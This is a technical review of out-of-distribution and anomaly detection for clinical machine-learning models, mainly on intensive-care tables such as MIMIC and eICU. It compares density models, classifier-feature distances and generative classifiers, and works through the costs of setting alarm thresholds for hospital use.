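Masking can explain why the density models did not do better at a factor of 10. Suppose a record has 588 independent standard normal variables and a detector uses their exact density. Multiplying one variable by ten gives an AUROC of only about 0.79, partly because a value close to zero is still ordinary after the multiplication. This is near the 0.807 for probabilistic PCA, although the real columns are neither independent nor normal. But the calculated AUROC rises to 0.98 for a factor of 100 and more than 0.99 for a factor of 1,000, while the best real detectors levelled off at around 0.90. Zeros in the data may explain this difference, because multiplying them changes nothing. If a fifth of the values were zero, no detector could exceed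 0.90.

A column multiplied by 1,000 is a data error, so a warning is correct whether or not the prediction changes. But the test changes only one column, unlike a real typing error. If someone enters a heart rate of 80 as 800, the mean, maximum, standard deviation and skewness change in every window that contains the reading. Each reading lies in two to four of the seven windows, so the mistake changes 8 to 16 columns. A real error of this kind should therefore be easier for a density model to detect than the change in the test.

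### Patients missing from the training data

In the second test, Ulmer and colleagues removed a group of patients, trained the models on the rest, and checked whether the models flagged the missing group. They chose the groups with advice from medical professionals, using sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnosis. In MIMIC-III, they also used newborns as a group.

Every model, including the autoencoder and probabilistic PCA, failed on almost every group. The density models often did about as well as guessing, and some classifiers did much worse. The exception was newborns, who differed from the other patients in 70% of the columns, more than any other group in MIMIC-III.

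Flagging the newborns as unusual would have been justified, because models trained without them ranked their risk of death no better than guessing, and mostly worse (AUROC 0.34 to 0.52). Failing to flag many of the other groups would have done less harm. Excluding Bayes-by-Backprop, the classifiers trained without Black patients in MIMIC-III still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on them, and those trained without patients with thyroid disorders reached 0.81 on that group.

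Ulmer and colleagues are most concerned about emergency admissions in MIMIC-III. Models trained without these patients predicted their deaths less accurately, with AUROCs of roughly 0.71 to 0.75. Emergency patients made up 87% of the data, so removing them left only about 2,000 stays for training, and a model trained on so few might do worse on any patient. Still, the models barely detected that the emergency patients were unfamiliar, so they gave almost no warning that their predictions had become less reliable.

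The detectors may also have failed mainly because the groups were too similar to tell apart. Ulmer and colleagues checked that each group was different by testing every column for a difference in means. In MIMIC-III, 31% of the columns differed significantly between women and the remaining patients. But with about 14,800 training stays, a difference of just 0.043 standard deviations is significant at their 1% level. A detector that used a single column with such a difference would have an AUROC of only 0.51. Many small differences can add up, but a high share of significant columns does not show that a detector could recognise individual patients from the group. A classifier trained on both groups to tell them apart, like the oracle that Li and colleagues used for images, would give a better idea of how much detection is possible.

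Azizmalayeri and colleagues found much the same with more detectors. When they divided eICU patients by age or ethnicity, no AUROC exceeded 0.62. Dividing patients by sex gave AUROCs close to 0.5 in both eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data.

Detection was easier on MIMIC-IV when the models were trained on patients first admitted to the cardiac vascular unit and patients from all other units were treated as OOD. A variational autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.797, and the transformer's largest probability reached 0.776. The autoencoder would still be hard to use in practice, because the threshold that caught 95% of the patients from other units also flagged 72% of the cardiac patients. The normalizing flow had an AUROC of 0.318, so it tended to rate the cardiac patients as more unusual than the others.

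### Patients from other hospitals

The detectors were much better at recognising records from another collection. Ulmer and colleagues treated all of eICU as OOD for models trained on MIMIC-III, and vice versa. The density models did best in both directions. The two collections hardly overlapped when projected onto the same two-dimensional map. The anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop recognised eICU patients fairly well after training on MIMIC-III, but did not do as well in the opposite direction.

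Yet the mortality classifiers, apart from Bayes-by-Backprop, ranked patients' risk at least as well on the other collection as on their own, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.91. An alarm on every record would have correctly flagged that the patients came from a different collection, but would have wrongly suggested that the model ranked their risk less well. The alarm could still have been useful if the predicted risks had become too high or too low overall, which AUROC doesn't measure.

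Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a similar test with eICU and MIMIC-IV, using only the variables the two databases share. The table also includes their results for the care units.

| Detector | Trained on eICU, tested on MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, tested on eICU | Trained on cardiac patients, tested on other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.794 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.751 |
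| Normalizing flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance, plain network | 0.843 | 0.989 | 0.680 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 |
| Largest probability, plain network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.660 |
| Largest probability, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.650 |
| Largest probability, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.776 |

They conclude that far-OOD detection is almost solved for this kind of data. The best detectors' results support this, but a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The autoencoder trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.965 but a false-positive rate of 17.5% at 95% detection, while the flow's false-positive rate on the same test was zero.

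The newer results show that distances in a classifier's features can match density models, although confidence scores are unreliable. This corrects the earlier view that classifiers are poor detectors on medical tables. Ulmer and colleagues had tested only scores based on the classifiers' predictions, and Zadorozhny and colleagues then advised using density models and left classifiers out of their own tests.

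Azizmalayeri and colleagues also dispute the idea, which Vaze and colleagues proposed for images, that a better classifier is a better detector. The transformer predicted deaths best, but the Mahalanobis distance detected OOD patients from the other collection better with the ResNet. Their figures for the largest probability do fit the idea, because the transformer came first, the ResNet second and the plain network last both at predicting deaths and at recognising patients from the other collection.

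Testing a detector on records from a different collection shows whether it can recognise where a record came from. Some columns count how often staff took a measurement, which varies between hospitals. A detector could use these counts to identify the source without detecting anything medically unusual about a patient. Success on this test therefore doesn't show that it would flag a patient with a rare disease.

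### New diseases and treatments in Amsterdam

Zadorozhny and colleagues tested the detection of unusual patients more directly, comparing six detectors, including a normalizing flow, on data from the intensive care unit of Amsterdam University Medical Centers. The underlying task was to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge. The main table had 56 columns, mostly averages of single measurements over 24 hours.

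The flow had an AUROC above 0.90 for 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and for 140 with suspected COVID-19. The autoencoder, variational autoencoder and probabilistic PCA had AUROCs above 0.70 for the confirmed cases. The flow reached 0.97 to 0.98 for the 774 patients who received norepinephrine, which supports blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, and the 57 who received enoximone, which helps the heart pump.

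These results are much better than those for patients missing from MIMIC-III or eICU, perhaps because the groups were more distinctive. Patients who need norepinephrine are usually much sicker than patients about to leave intensive care. In another test, the researchers trained the detectors on patients' last day in the unit and scored their earlier days. The flow identified patients four or five days before discharge almost perfectly, though a detector can do well on such tests by responding to how ill patients are.

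The COVID-19 patients may have looked unusual because of changes in equipment, treatment or record-keeping rather than because of their disease. The public version of the Amsterdam data covers 2003 to 2016, so if the training records came from those years, the COVID-19 patients' records were newer. The flow's success on suspected cases fits this explanation, since some of those patients presumably didn't have the disease. Running the same test on patients from 2020 who had other illnesses would help to separate the effects of date and disease.

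Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest using SHAP, which divides a score among the variables, to find out what causes an alarm. SHAP estimates how much the score changes when a variable's value is added to different combinations of the others, and averages the changes. In the two-variable example, it would attribute almost all of the density score at the point (1, 1000) to x₂.

They propose two ways to use it:

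- Divide patients by a single variable, such as heart rate, train on one part, and check whether SHAP ranks that variable highly for patients in the other part.
- Show doctors the records with the most unusual scores and the variables behind each score, so that they can judge whether the alarm makes medical sense.

The second check could have helped with the COVID-19 patients. Alarms caused by lung measurements would probably reflect the disease, while alarms caused by a measurement that the hospital had started taking differently would suggest a change in the records. Zadorozhny and colleagues described these checks and timed the calculations but did not report which variables caused the alarms. Computing one explanation took about 1.8 seconds with probabilistic PCA, 24 seconds with the flow and 68 seconds with LOF. They also warned that SHAP can divide a contribution among several correlated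 variables, which would be a particular problem with 588 overlapping columns.

The flow did worse on a second Amsterdam table, in which 84 of the 150 columns held categories rather than measurements. It was poor at detecting one group of patients who had died in intensive care. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that flows are unsuited to categorical data, but the group contained only four patients, too few to support a conclusion.

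### Flow likelihoods on 47 tables

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested whether the reversed rankings that flows produce on images are also common in tables. For each of the 47 tables in *ADBench*, they trained a simple flow called NICE on half of the normal rows and scored the remaining rows by likelihood.

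The flow had the best average AUROC of 14 detectors, at 0.8575. DRL, a recent neural method, was second with 0.8363, and LOF had 0.8169. The flow ranked first or second on 40% of the tables and ninth or lower on only 6%. On one table, a dataset of yeast proteins, it did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.465. It also outperformed RealNVP, a more flexible flow, so greater flexibility again did not improve detection.

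The researchers chose each detector's settings to give the highest average AUROC over these same tables. Choosing settings this way requires knowing which rows are anomalies, so all the averages are probably higher than a user could expect on new data. The comparison between detectors is more reliable than the averages themselves, because all the detectors had the same advantage.

The 13 competing methods were all anomaly detectors, such as LOF, isolation forest and one-class neural networks. None used the confidence of a classifier trained for another task. The results are therefore good evidence that a flow's likelihood works on ordinary tables, but they don't show that it works better than a mortality model's confidence.

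A low AUROC can mean that a density model has failed or that nothing could detect the anomalies. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues define a result as counterintuitive only if it meets two conditions:

1. More than a share β of the rival detectors have a higher AUROC than the flow.
2. The smallest lead among those better rivals is greater than γ.

None of the 47 tables met both conditions at any of the tested values of β (8/13 to 12/13) and γ (0.3 to 0.6). On the yeast data, only seven of the 13 competing methods had a higher AUROC than the flow, one of them by just 0.0002, and eight of the 13, like the flow, had AUROCs below 0.5.

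However, no table could have qualified at these thresholds, because the second condition used a γ of 0.3 or more and the largest lead of any rival on any table was 0.166. Kim and colleagues report that no table qualified when they lowered γ to 0.002 either. But even then the condition is demanding, because a single rival with a tiny lead disqualifies a case. The Glow with an AUROC of 0.064 on house numbers is a clear example of the problem in images. If one of its rivals were another flow with an AUROC of 0.07, the smallest lead would be 0.006, and the case would no longer count at any of the original thresholds. Only one table in 47 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is simpler and more convincing evidence that reversals are rare.

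The flow scored only 0.318 on cardiac patients, so such failures can still happen in medical tables. All six other density-based detectors in the study by Azizmalayeri and colleagues scored at least 0.28 higher. The smallest gap falls just short of the original threshold of 0.3, although the definition seems designed to identify this kind of failure.

### Why reversals are rarer in tables

According to Kim and colleagues, one reason likelihoods seldom reverse in tables is that tables have fewer variables, so small differences in spread between ordinary and unusual data have less chance to add up.

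If independent variables are again standard normal in the ordinary data but have a standard deviation of 0.9 in the unusual data, the size of the reversal depends on the number of variables.

| Number of variables | AUROC of the density score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 |

Kim and colleagues prove a more general version. If the unusual data have sufficiently lower entropy than the training data, a lower bound on the normal data's average advantage in log-likelihood falls in proportion to the number of variables. The advantage itself may not fall, so they need a stronger condition on each variable to guarantee that the unusual data have the higher average log-likelihood.

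They also tested the effect of dimension on images by reducing each image to fewer, approximately independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. For a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-100, where the likelihood ranked the two datasets correctly, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862. Using fewer variables therefore weakened the reversal but did not remove it.

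The evidence from real tables is less clear. InternetAds, the widest table in *ADBench*, has 1,555 columns. The flow's AUROC was 0.818 when the table was compressed to 500 components and 0.858 at 450, but it was highest, at 0.875, on the original columns. Kim and colleagues do not regard this as conclusive.

The second reason is that columns in a table are usually less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels, whose correlations mislead flows on images. To compare datasets, Kim and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of variables. This ratio was 0.02 or less for four image datasets, but between 0.39 and 0.81 for the four tables they list as examples.

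Strong correlations may also explain some of the flow's weaker results on tables. Of the 28 tables where it did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. Low ratios may also be common among the 19 tables where the flow did well, so the 82% is hard to interpret without the same figure for that group.

By these standards, the intensive-care tables are less typical than they look. Ulmer and colleagues derived their 588 columns from only 14 measurements, so the intrinsic dimension is probably far below 588. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the same kind of columns, while the Amsterdam table, where the flow did so well, had only 56 columns with much less repetition. The overlap between columns may partly explain why the flow failed on cardiac patients, but it can't be the whole reason, since the flow separated eICU from MIMIC-IV perfectly with the same kind of columns. A reversal also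 requires the unusual patients to be easier to predict than the ordinary ones, and nobody has shown whether that was true of the patients from other units.

Genetic data are the clearest case where the explanation for ordinary tables doesn't apply. A table of gene activity can have tens of thousands of columns, and genes in the same biological pathway tend to rise and fall together. Kim and colleagues therefore exclude such tables from their claim and did not test them. They note that biologists usually reduce the data first, for example by combining more than 25,000 genes into a smaller number of gene sets. Likelihood could fail to detect unusual inputs from the raw columns, as it does with images, but might work on the gene sets.

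### A density model that needs no fitting

All of these density models have to be trained separately for each table. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja, 2026) proposes a transformer called ICED that is trained once, on artificial tables whose exact densities are known. A user gives it a table of ordinary rows and some new rows, and it returns a score for each new row without further training. The score estimates log p(x) plus an unknown constant that is the same for every row, so it can rank the rows of one table.

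The artificial tables come from mixtures of normal and heavy-tailed distributions, some of which the researchers distort with normalizing flows. Part of the training rewards the model for ranking rows correctly by density. The model has to place rows with very low density below the ordinary range but doesn't have to estimate exactly how low they are. This suits anomaly detection, where the difference between log densities of −500,002 and −400,000 nats seldom matters.

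Marszałek and colleagues report that ICED is competitive with the strongest specialised methods for density estimation, OOD detection, anomaly detection and generating extra data. Hospitals could benefit from a detector that needs no tuning, because they rarely have labelled examples of the errors they want to catch.

ICED's training gives two reasons for caution with patient records. The artificial tables had between 2 and 50 columns before any categories were added, far fewer than the 588 in the mortality task. The added categories were also independent of every other column, whereas real categories are related to other columns. For example, a diagnosis of kidney failure makes a high creatinine more likely, and a record of pregnancy is plausible only for some patients. ICED may therefore have had little training in detecting a category and a measurement that are each common but rarely occur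 together.

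## Choosing and combining detectors for clinical use

Researchers disagree about which detector a hospital should use and what it should detect. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict deaths in intensive care. One patient's record might list a glucose of 99 in a column meant for mmol/L because the laboratory reported it in mg/dL, but the model doesn't use glucose. Another patient might have a disease that didn't exist when the hospital collected its training data, but have measurements that are ordinary both separately and in combination.

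### The advice on which detector to use

Zadorozhny and colleagues advise using a density model instead of the classifier's own uncertainty, because classifiers can be very confident where they have no training data and because density models had done better in earlier tests on tabular medical data. They accept that density models have limitations too.

A density model of the whole record would flag the glucose error. If glucose has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 mmol/L, the value of 99 is 30 standard deviations above the mean and lowers the log-density by about 460 nats. That drop is 27 times the standard deviation of the score for a record with 588 independent columns. The model would not flag the patient with the new disease, because nothing in that patient's record is unusual.

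Azizmalayeri and colleagues dispute this, because distances in a classifier's feature space performed as well as density models in their tests. A hospital can also add a distance-based detector to an existing classifier without retraining it. But this detector would catch the glucose error only if the classifier takes glucose as an input and its features retain that information. Without that input, no score computed from the classifier can depend on glucose. The detector would miss the new disease too, since ordinary measurements produce ordinary features.

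Li and colleagues reject both kinds of detector in principle, because neither estimates the probability that an input came from a different distribution. They think the most natural solution is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else", but their own test showed that this works only if the training examples resemble the unusual inputs that will arrive in use.

Training examples of the glucose error can be made by multiplying ordinary glucose values by 18, which converts them to mg/dL, and a classifier can learn to recognise them. Nobody can make examples of a disease that doesn't exist yet. If its patients have exactly the same distribution of measurements as ordinary patients, even a classifier trained on both groups could not separate them. A hospital would need another source of information, such as a new laboratory test.

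### Detecting wrong predictions instead

A doctor may care more about whether a prediction is wrong than whether the record is unusual. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a detector should aim to reject wrong predictions. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and call the task out-of-model-scope detection. A perfect detector would then accept the glucose patient's record if the error leaves the prediction correct, and reject the new-disease patient's record if the prediction is wrong.

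One argument for this goal is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't determine the step at which the images become out-of-distribution, but each prediction is still either right or wrong.

They also asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated one by using the known source of every image, then tested it on 27 sets of OOD images, using two networks for each set. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests, because the networks also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more errors when the OOD images were altered copies of ordinary ones, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

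The 7% depends on how many OOD images the tests contain. If the ResNet-34 receives 10,000 images and only 1% of them show new classes, it gets all 100 of those wrong, along with about 624 of the ordinary images. A perfect OOD detector would catch only 14% of these errors. In a hospital where unusual records are rare, most wrong predictions would also be about ordinary patients.

Which detector looks best also depends on the goal. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and got different rankings for detecting OOD images and for detecting errors. They also improved one detector by leaving out the training images that the network misclassified. This raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%.

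*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) measures success by the error rate among the predictions that a detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. If a classifier makes four predictions and only the third most confident is wrong, accepting the top one, two, three or all four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If only the least confident prediction were wrong, the average would be 0.063. A method can therefore improve its result by making fewer mistakes or by ranking them lower in confidence.

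Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from several research fields on photographs, wildlife images and microscope images of tissue. None consistently beat the classifier's largest label probability. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, with a vision transformer, the largest probability scored 0.063 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.095 (lower is better). Methods designed for OOD detection did best only on new classes that looked completely different from the training images.

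The largest label probability works well as a score on ordinary inputs. If a classifier outputs exactly p(y|x), its chance of being wrong is one minus that probability, so no other score computed from the input can rank its errors better. The score misses the glucose error because that error doesn't change the label probabilities.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make this score worse at detecting errors. Computers commonly store probabilities with 32 bits, and very high ones can round to exactly 1, so they can't be ranked against each other. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting a vision transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.859 to 0.949. A hospital that uses the largest probability as its score should therefore compute it with 64 bits.

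Researchers outside medicine also distinguish unusual inputs from wrong predictions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies this distinction to camera-based systems that help aircraft land, and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding a model's errors.

### Problems with this goal in hospitals

A wrong prediction is harder to define for patients than for photographs. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and 20 of them die. If the model's answer is "survives", it is wrong for 20 patients, even though the predicted risk was accurate. With only two outcomes, the risk also determines the model's confidence (its larger probability), since a 20% risk of death means 80% confidence in survival. A warning based on low confidence would therefore give a doctor no information beyond the displayed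 risk.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López (2026) studied models that diagnose conditions from several kinds of intensive care data and pass uncertain cases to a human expert, a method called selective prediction. Selective prediction could substantially worsen performance, because the models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about incorrect ones, particularly for rare conditions. Standard measures averaged over all conditions hid the problem. These results give reason to doubt that confidence scores will perform as well on patient data as they do on images.

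A detector that flags only wrong predictions would also leave the incorrect glucose value in the record, where a doctor might act on it. A hospital therefore has reason to use separate checks for the record and the prediction.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Both checks need a threshold. Guérin and colleagues leave open how to choose one, and Jaeger and colleagues note that research often neglects this step. The right threshold depends on how common the problems are and how much harm misses and false alarms cause.

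Let π be the share of records with a problem that the detector is supposed to catch. Let h be the share of these that it flags and f the share of other records that it flags. Let M be the cost of missing a problem and A the cost of dealing with an alarm. If staff fix the problem after every correct alarm, the detector saves πhM per record on average and costs [πh + (1 − π)f]A. It is worth using when

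πh / [πh + (1 − π)f] > A / M.

The left side is the precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as an alarm, at least one alarm in 20 has to be correct.

In a hypothetical example, 1% of 10,000 records contain a serious error, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision is about 15%. The detector is worth using if missing an error is more than 6.5 times as bad as having to check an alarm. If checking an alarm takes five minutes and missing an error is as bad as losing 100 minutes of work, the detector saves the equivalent of about 100 hours of work.

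If only 0.1% of the records contain an error, the same detector raises nine correct alarms and about 500 false ones. It would then break even only if a miss took up 57 times as much time as an alarm. With the times given above, the hospital would lose about 27 hours.

A detector's false-alarm rate can matter just as much. Even if 1% of records contained errors, the variational autoencoder that flagged 72% of ordinary cardiac patients to catch 95% of the others would be correct in only 1 of every 76 alarms.

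The same comparison determines the best threshold. A hospital should flag a record when the probability of a problem, given everything in the record, is greater than A/M, which is 5% in this example. In the earlier example of missing decimal points, the probability of an error is far above this threshold for the recorded potassium of 45 and well below it for the recorded 8. The hospital should therefore question the 45 and leave the 8 to its usual alert for dangerous results. Asking a doctor to confirm that the 8 is not a typing error could delay treatment.

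The calculation assumes that staff act on every correct alarm. If they act on only half, the smallest worthwhile value of M/A doubles from 6.5 to 13. This share could fall as false alarms increase, because people tend to stop responding to alarms that are mostly false (alarm fatigue). With a lower threshold, the detector might then flag more errors but staff might act on fewer of them. For the new-disease patient, an alarm is useful only if the doctor can act on it, such as by ignoring the predicted risk or ordering another test.

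Hiding the prediction instead of adding a warning also has drawbacks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians decided how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The three possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians saw AI predictions for all three causes in one condition, while in another the researchers withheld the predictions likely to do harm.

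Withholding these predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. But it increased false negatives, where clinicians failed to treat a condition the patient had. The researchers point out that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients. An assessment of an alarm's drawbacks should therefore include any treatment errors it causes, as well as the time it takes.

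The experiment did not measure alarm fatigue, and it assumed that some mechanism could identify harmful predictions. A real detector would also withhold some useful predictions. Displaying the prediction with a specific message, such as "glucose may be in the wrong unit", might have a different effect from withholding it.

### Range checks beside a joint density

A hospital can combine detectors that catch different problems, such as limits on each column to catch extreme values and a joint density model to catch unusual combinations of values.

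If either check can raise an alarm, their false alarms add up, so the hospital has to split the false-alarm rate it will accept between them. Suppose it accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary records and allows each check 0.5%. With 588 independent, normally distributed columns, the limit on each column rises from 4.3 to about 4.45 standard deviations. Adding a joint density makes the range checks only slightly less sensitive. The overall false-alarm rate can't exceed 1%, and it will be lower if the two checks often flag the same records.

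A joint density of all 588 columns could still miss the swapped pressures because of masking. Suppose systolic pressure has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, diastolic pressure has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation is 0.7. A record with 80 systolic and 120 diastolic has values 2 standard deviations below and 3.3 above their means. Neither would trigger a range check, but the squared Mahalanobis distance of the pair is

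[2² + 2 × 0.7 × 2 × 3.33 + 3.33²] / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 48.

Only about one ordinary pair of pressures in 26 billion would be this unusual, so a density model of the two pressures alone would flag it. But if the other 586 columns are independent standard normal variables, a density model of all 588 columns, set to flag 1% of ordinary records, would flag this record only about 14% of the time.

This suggests fitting separate joint densities to small groups of related measurements, such as blood pressures, blood gases and kidney tests. The allowed false-alarm rate has to be divided among the groups, but clinicians would find an alarm from one group easier to interpret. Separate densities would not detect impossible combinations of measurements from different groups, though a density model of the whole record might catch some of these.

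For images, a comparable first check is whether the software has received the right kind of image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that, without this check, diagnostic software can produce spurious probabilities for images unrelated to its task. Because hospitals usually take medical images under standard conditions, the paper examines whether detecting unrelated images requires deep learning.

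### Letting clinicians choose the variables

Clinicians could also choose which variables a density model covers. They might include measurements that affect treatment or reveal faults in the record, and leave out hospital identifiers and repeated summaries of the same measurement. This would reduce masking. Suppose a record has one value five standard deviations from the mean, and the detector flags 1% of ordinary records. Cutting 588 independent columns to 30 raises the chance of flagging that record from about 5% to 63%.

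The choice of variables for the joint density should not depend only on which ones the classifier uses, because the density model would then miss the glucose error. Clinicians cannot foresee every fault either, but simple range checks on the excluded columns would catch the largest errors there without adding those columns to the density.

The number and type of variables also affect which density model is suitable. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that kernel density estimates get exponentially worse as variables are added, while autoencoders and probabilistic PCA are less affected because they compress the data. LOF becomes slow and needs a lot of memory when there are many records.

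For a table of moderate size, a simple model may be enough. Marszałek and colleagues compared 26 methods on the tables in *ADBench*. Their pretrained transformer came third with an average AUROC of 0.883, but a Gaussian mixture reached 0.879 and a nearest-neighbour method 0.871. All the methods received a clean set of ordinary rows for comparison, but a hospital's past records will contain some errors. A density model fitted to those records could treat the errors as normal. Removing impossible values before fitting the model would reduce this risk.

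### Densities over a classifier's features

A density model can also describe a classifier's features, as in the Mahalanobis detector that did well on intensive care data. Features are particularly attractive when the raw data have thousands of columns. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) tests this kind of approach on DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that laboratories measure with arrays. Its best detector works on a learned representation of the data and needs no OOD examples for training.

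On 33 prospectively collected clinical samples, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.976 across two versions of the array. Distance-based methods, including the Mahalanobis distance, scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in the study. The clinical samples included rare tumour types and unusual cases, which makes the test more realistic than one with artificial errors. But with so few samples, a few different results could change the figures considerably, and the researchers plan a more comprehensive clinical test.

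Li and colleagues combined a feature-space distance with a confidence score by adding the normalized Mahalanobis distance to the normalized largest-probability score. The combination helped some networks detect pictures of textures, but had no clear advantage for unfamiliar plants and animals or for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. More elaborate combinations did not consistently beat the separate scores either.

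Neither score can recover information that the features have lost, but a density model of the raw measurements can recover some of it. For the glucose patient, it would therefore be sensible to combine a feature-space distance, which can detect patients whose features are unusual, with a separate check on the measurements, which can detect errors that the features don't reflect.

### One model for the label and the density

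A generative classifier can both predict the label and detect unusual inputs, since its class densities give both the label and p(x). It can distinguish a patient who resembles both those who died and those who survived from a patient who resembles neither group. Both patients could have a 50% predicted probability of death, but p(x) would be much lower for the second.

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built such a model for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their normalizing flow maps each image to a mixture of Gaussians, one per class. The training loss is

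L = L_X + β L_Y,

where L_X measures how well the model describes the images and L_Y how well it separates the classes. A larger β puts more weight on the labels. To detect OOD images, they used a typicality test. The table gives its average AUROC for 15 kinds of damage to the images, such as noise, blur and snow.

| Model | Label accuracy | AUROC for damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Density only (β = 0) | none | 0.775 |
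| β = 2 | 71.7% | 0.736 |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 0.659 |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 0.558 |
| Labels only (β = ∞) | 76.3% | 0.442 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77.4% | not tested |

Detection got worse as classification improved. Mackowiak and colleagues consider β = 2 the most robust compromise, although the model with this setting was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet and needed about twice as much computation. Its AUROC for detection was above 0.95 for fog and reduced contrast, but 0.44 for changes in brightness and 0.31 for snow. Values below 0.5 mean that the model tended to rate the damaged images as more normal than undamaged ones.

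The generative classifiers did not label damaged images more accurately than the ResNet, but they were less overconfident. Among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, about 2.0% of the ResNet's were wrong, compared with 1.2% for the model with β = 2.

Generative classifiers did better in later experiments where they had to cope with a change in the inputs instead of detecting it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* trained diffusion models to classify tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from a fourth. The diffusion models labelled 90.8% of the fourth hospital's images correctly, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary classifier. They were also slightly more accurate on images from the original three hospitals (98.3% compared with 95.2%).

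Results on other data were mixed. For classifying online comments, a generative model raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. Training an ordinary classifier to learn the text density p(x) alongside the label did not improve accuracy on that group, so the benefit seems to require a separate density for each class.

A simulation in the same paper suggests when this benefit disappears. The data had one reliable feature, one misleading feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. A simple generative classifier made almost no use of the misleading feature after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to reach that point. But when the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, with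 or without the misleading correlation. Most clinical measurements predict death only loosely, so patient records may be closer to this less favourable case.

None of these experiments tested whether p(x) could identify unusual images. The researchers also say that making predictions takes an impractical amount of computation, especially with diffusion models. The diffusion classifier has to estimate how well each possible label explains the input, which takes several runs of the network per label. Choosing between two outcomes would therefore take less computation than choosing among a thousand.

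Class densities could also help keep a detector from flagging patients simply because their class is rare, a problem that Zadorozhny and colleagues raise. The hospital could compute a patient's density under every class and use the highest one. The log density of a patient from a class that makes up 1% of patients would then no longer be reduced by log 100, or 4.6 nats, because of the class's rarity. Zadorozhny and colleagues reject separate densities for each class because they say the hospital would first have to predict the patient's class, but using the highest density avoids that step.

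### A small error in one class's spread

Generative classifiers also carry a risk that an ordinary classifier avoids by ignoring irrelevant variables. In the two-variable example, x₂ has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Suppose the fitted model gets everything right except that it estimates the standard deviation as 1.01 for class −1. The log-density of x₂ = 1000 is then higher under class −1 than under class +1 by

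(1000² / 2) × (1 − 1/1.01²) − log 1.01 ≈ 9,850 nats.

The evidence from x₁ favours +1 by only about 3 nats, so the classifier becomes practically certain of −1. Chance produces an error of about 1% when a class has 5,000 training records, and at x₂ = 18 an error that size is already enough to reverse the prediction.

The glucose patient faces the same danger if the hospital replaces its model with a generative classifier that includes glucose. Suppose glucose is irrelevant to the outcome, but the fitted classifier overestimates glucose's standard deviation by 1% among patients who died. The mistaken 99 would then add about 9 nats to the log-odds of death and raise the predicted risk from 10% to 99.9%, whereas the original model would have left it at 10%.

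Giving every class the same spread removes this error because the squared terms cancel. Mackowiak and colleagues do this in the space their flow maps images to. Errors in the estimated means remain, and the model becomes less accurate if the spread of a relevant variable does differ between classes.

Checking p(x) before using the label is safer. With the 1% error, the log-density at (1, 1000) is still about −490,000 nats, so the model can flag the input even though its label is wrong. For the glucose patient, the software should withhold the 99.9% risk, report the suspicious glucose value, and recalculate the risk after someone corrects the unit.
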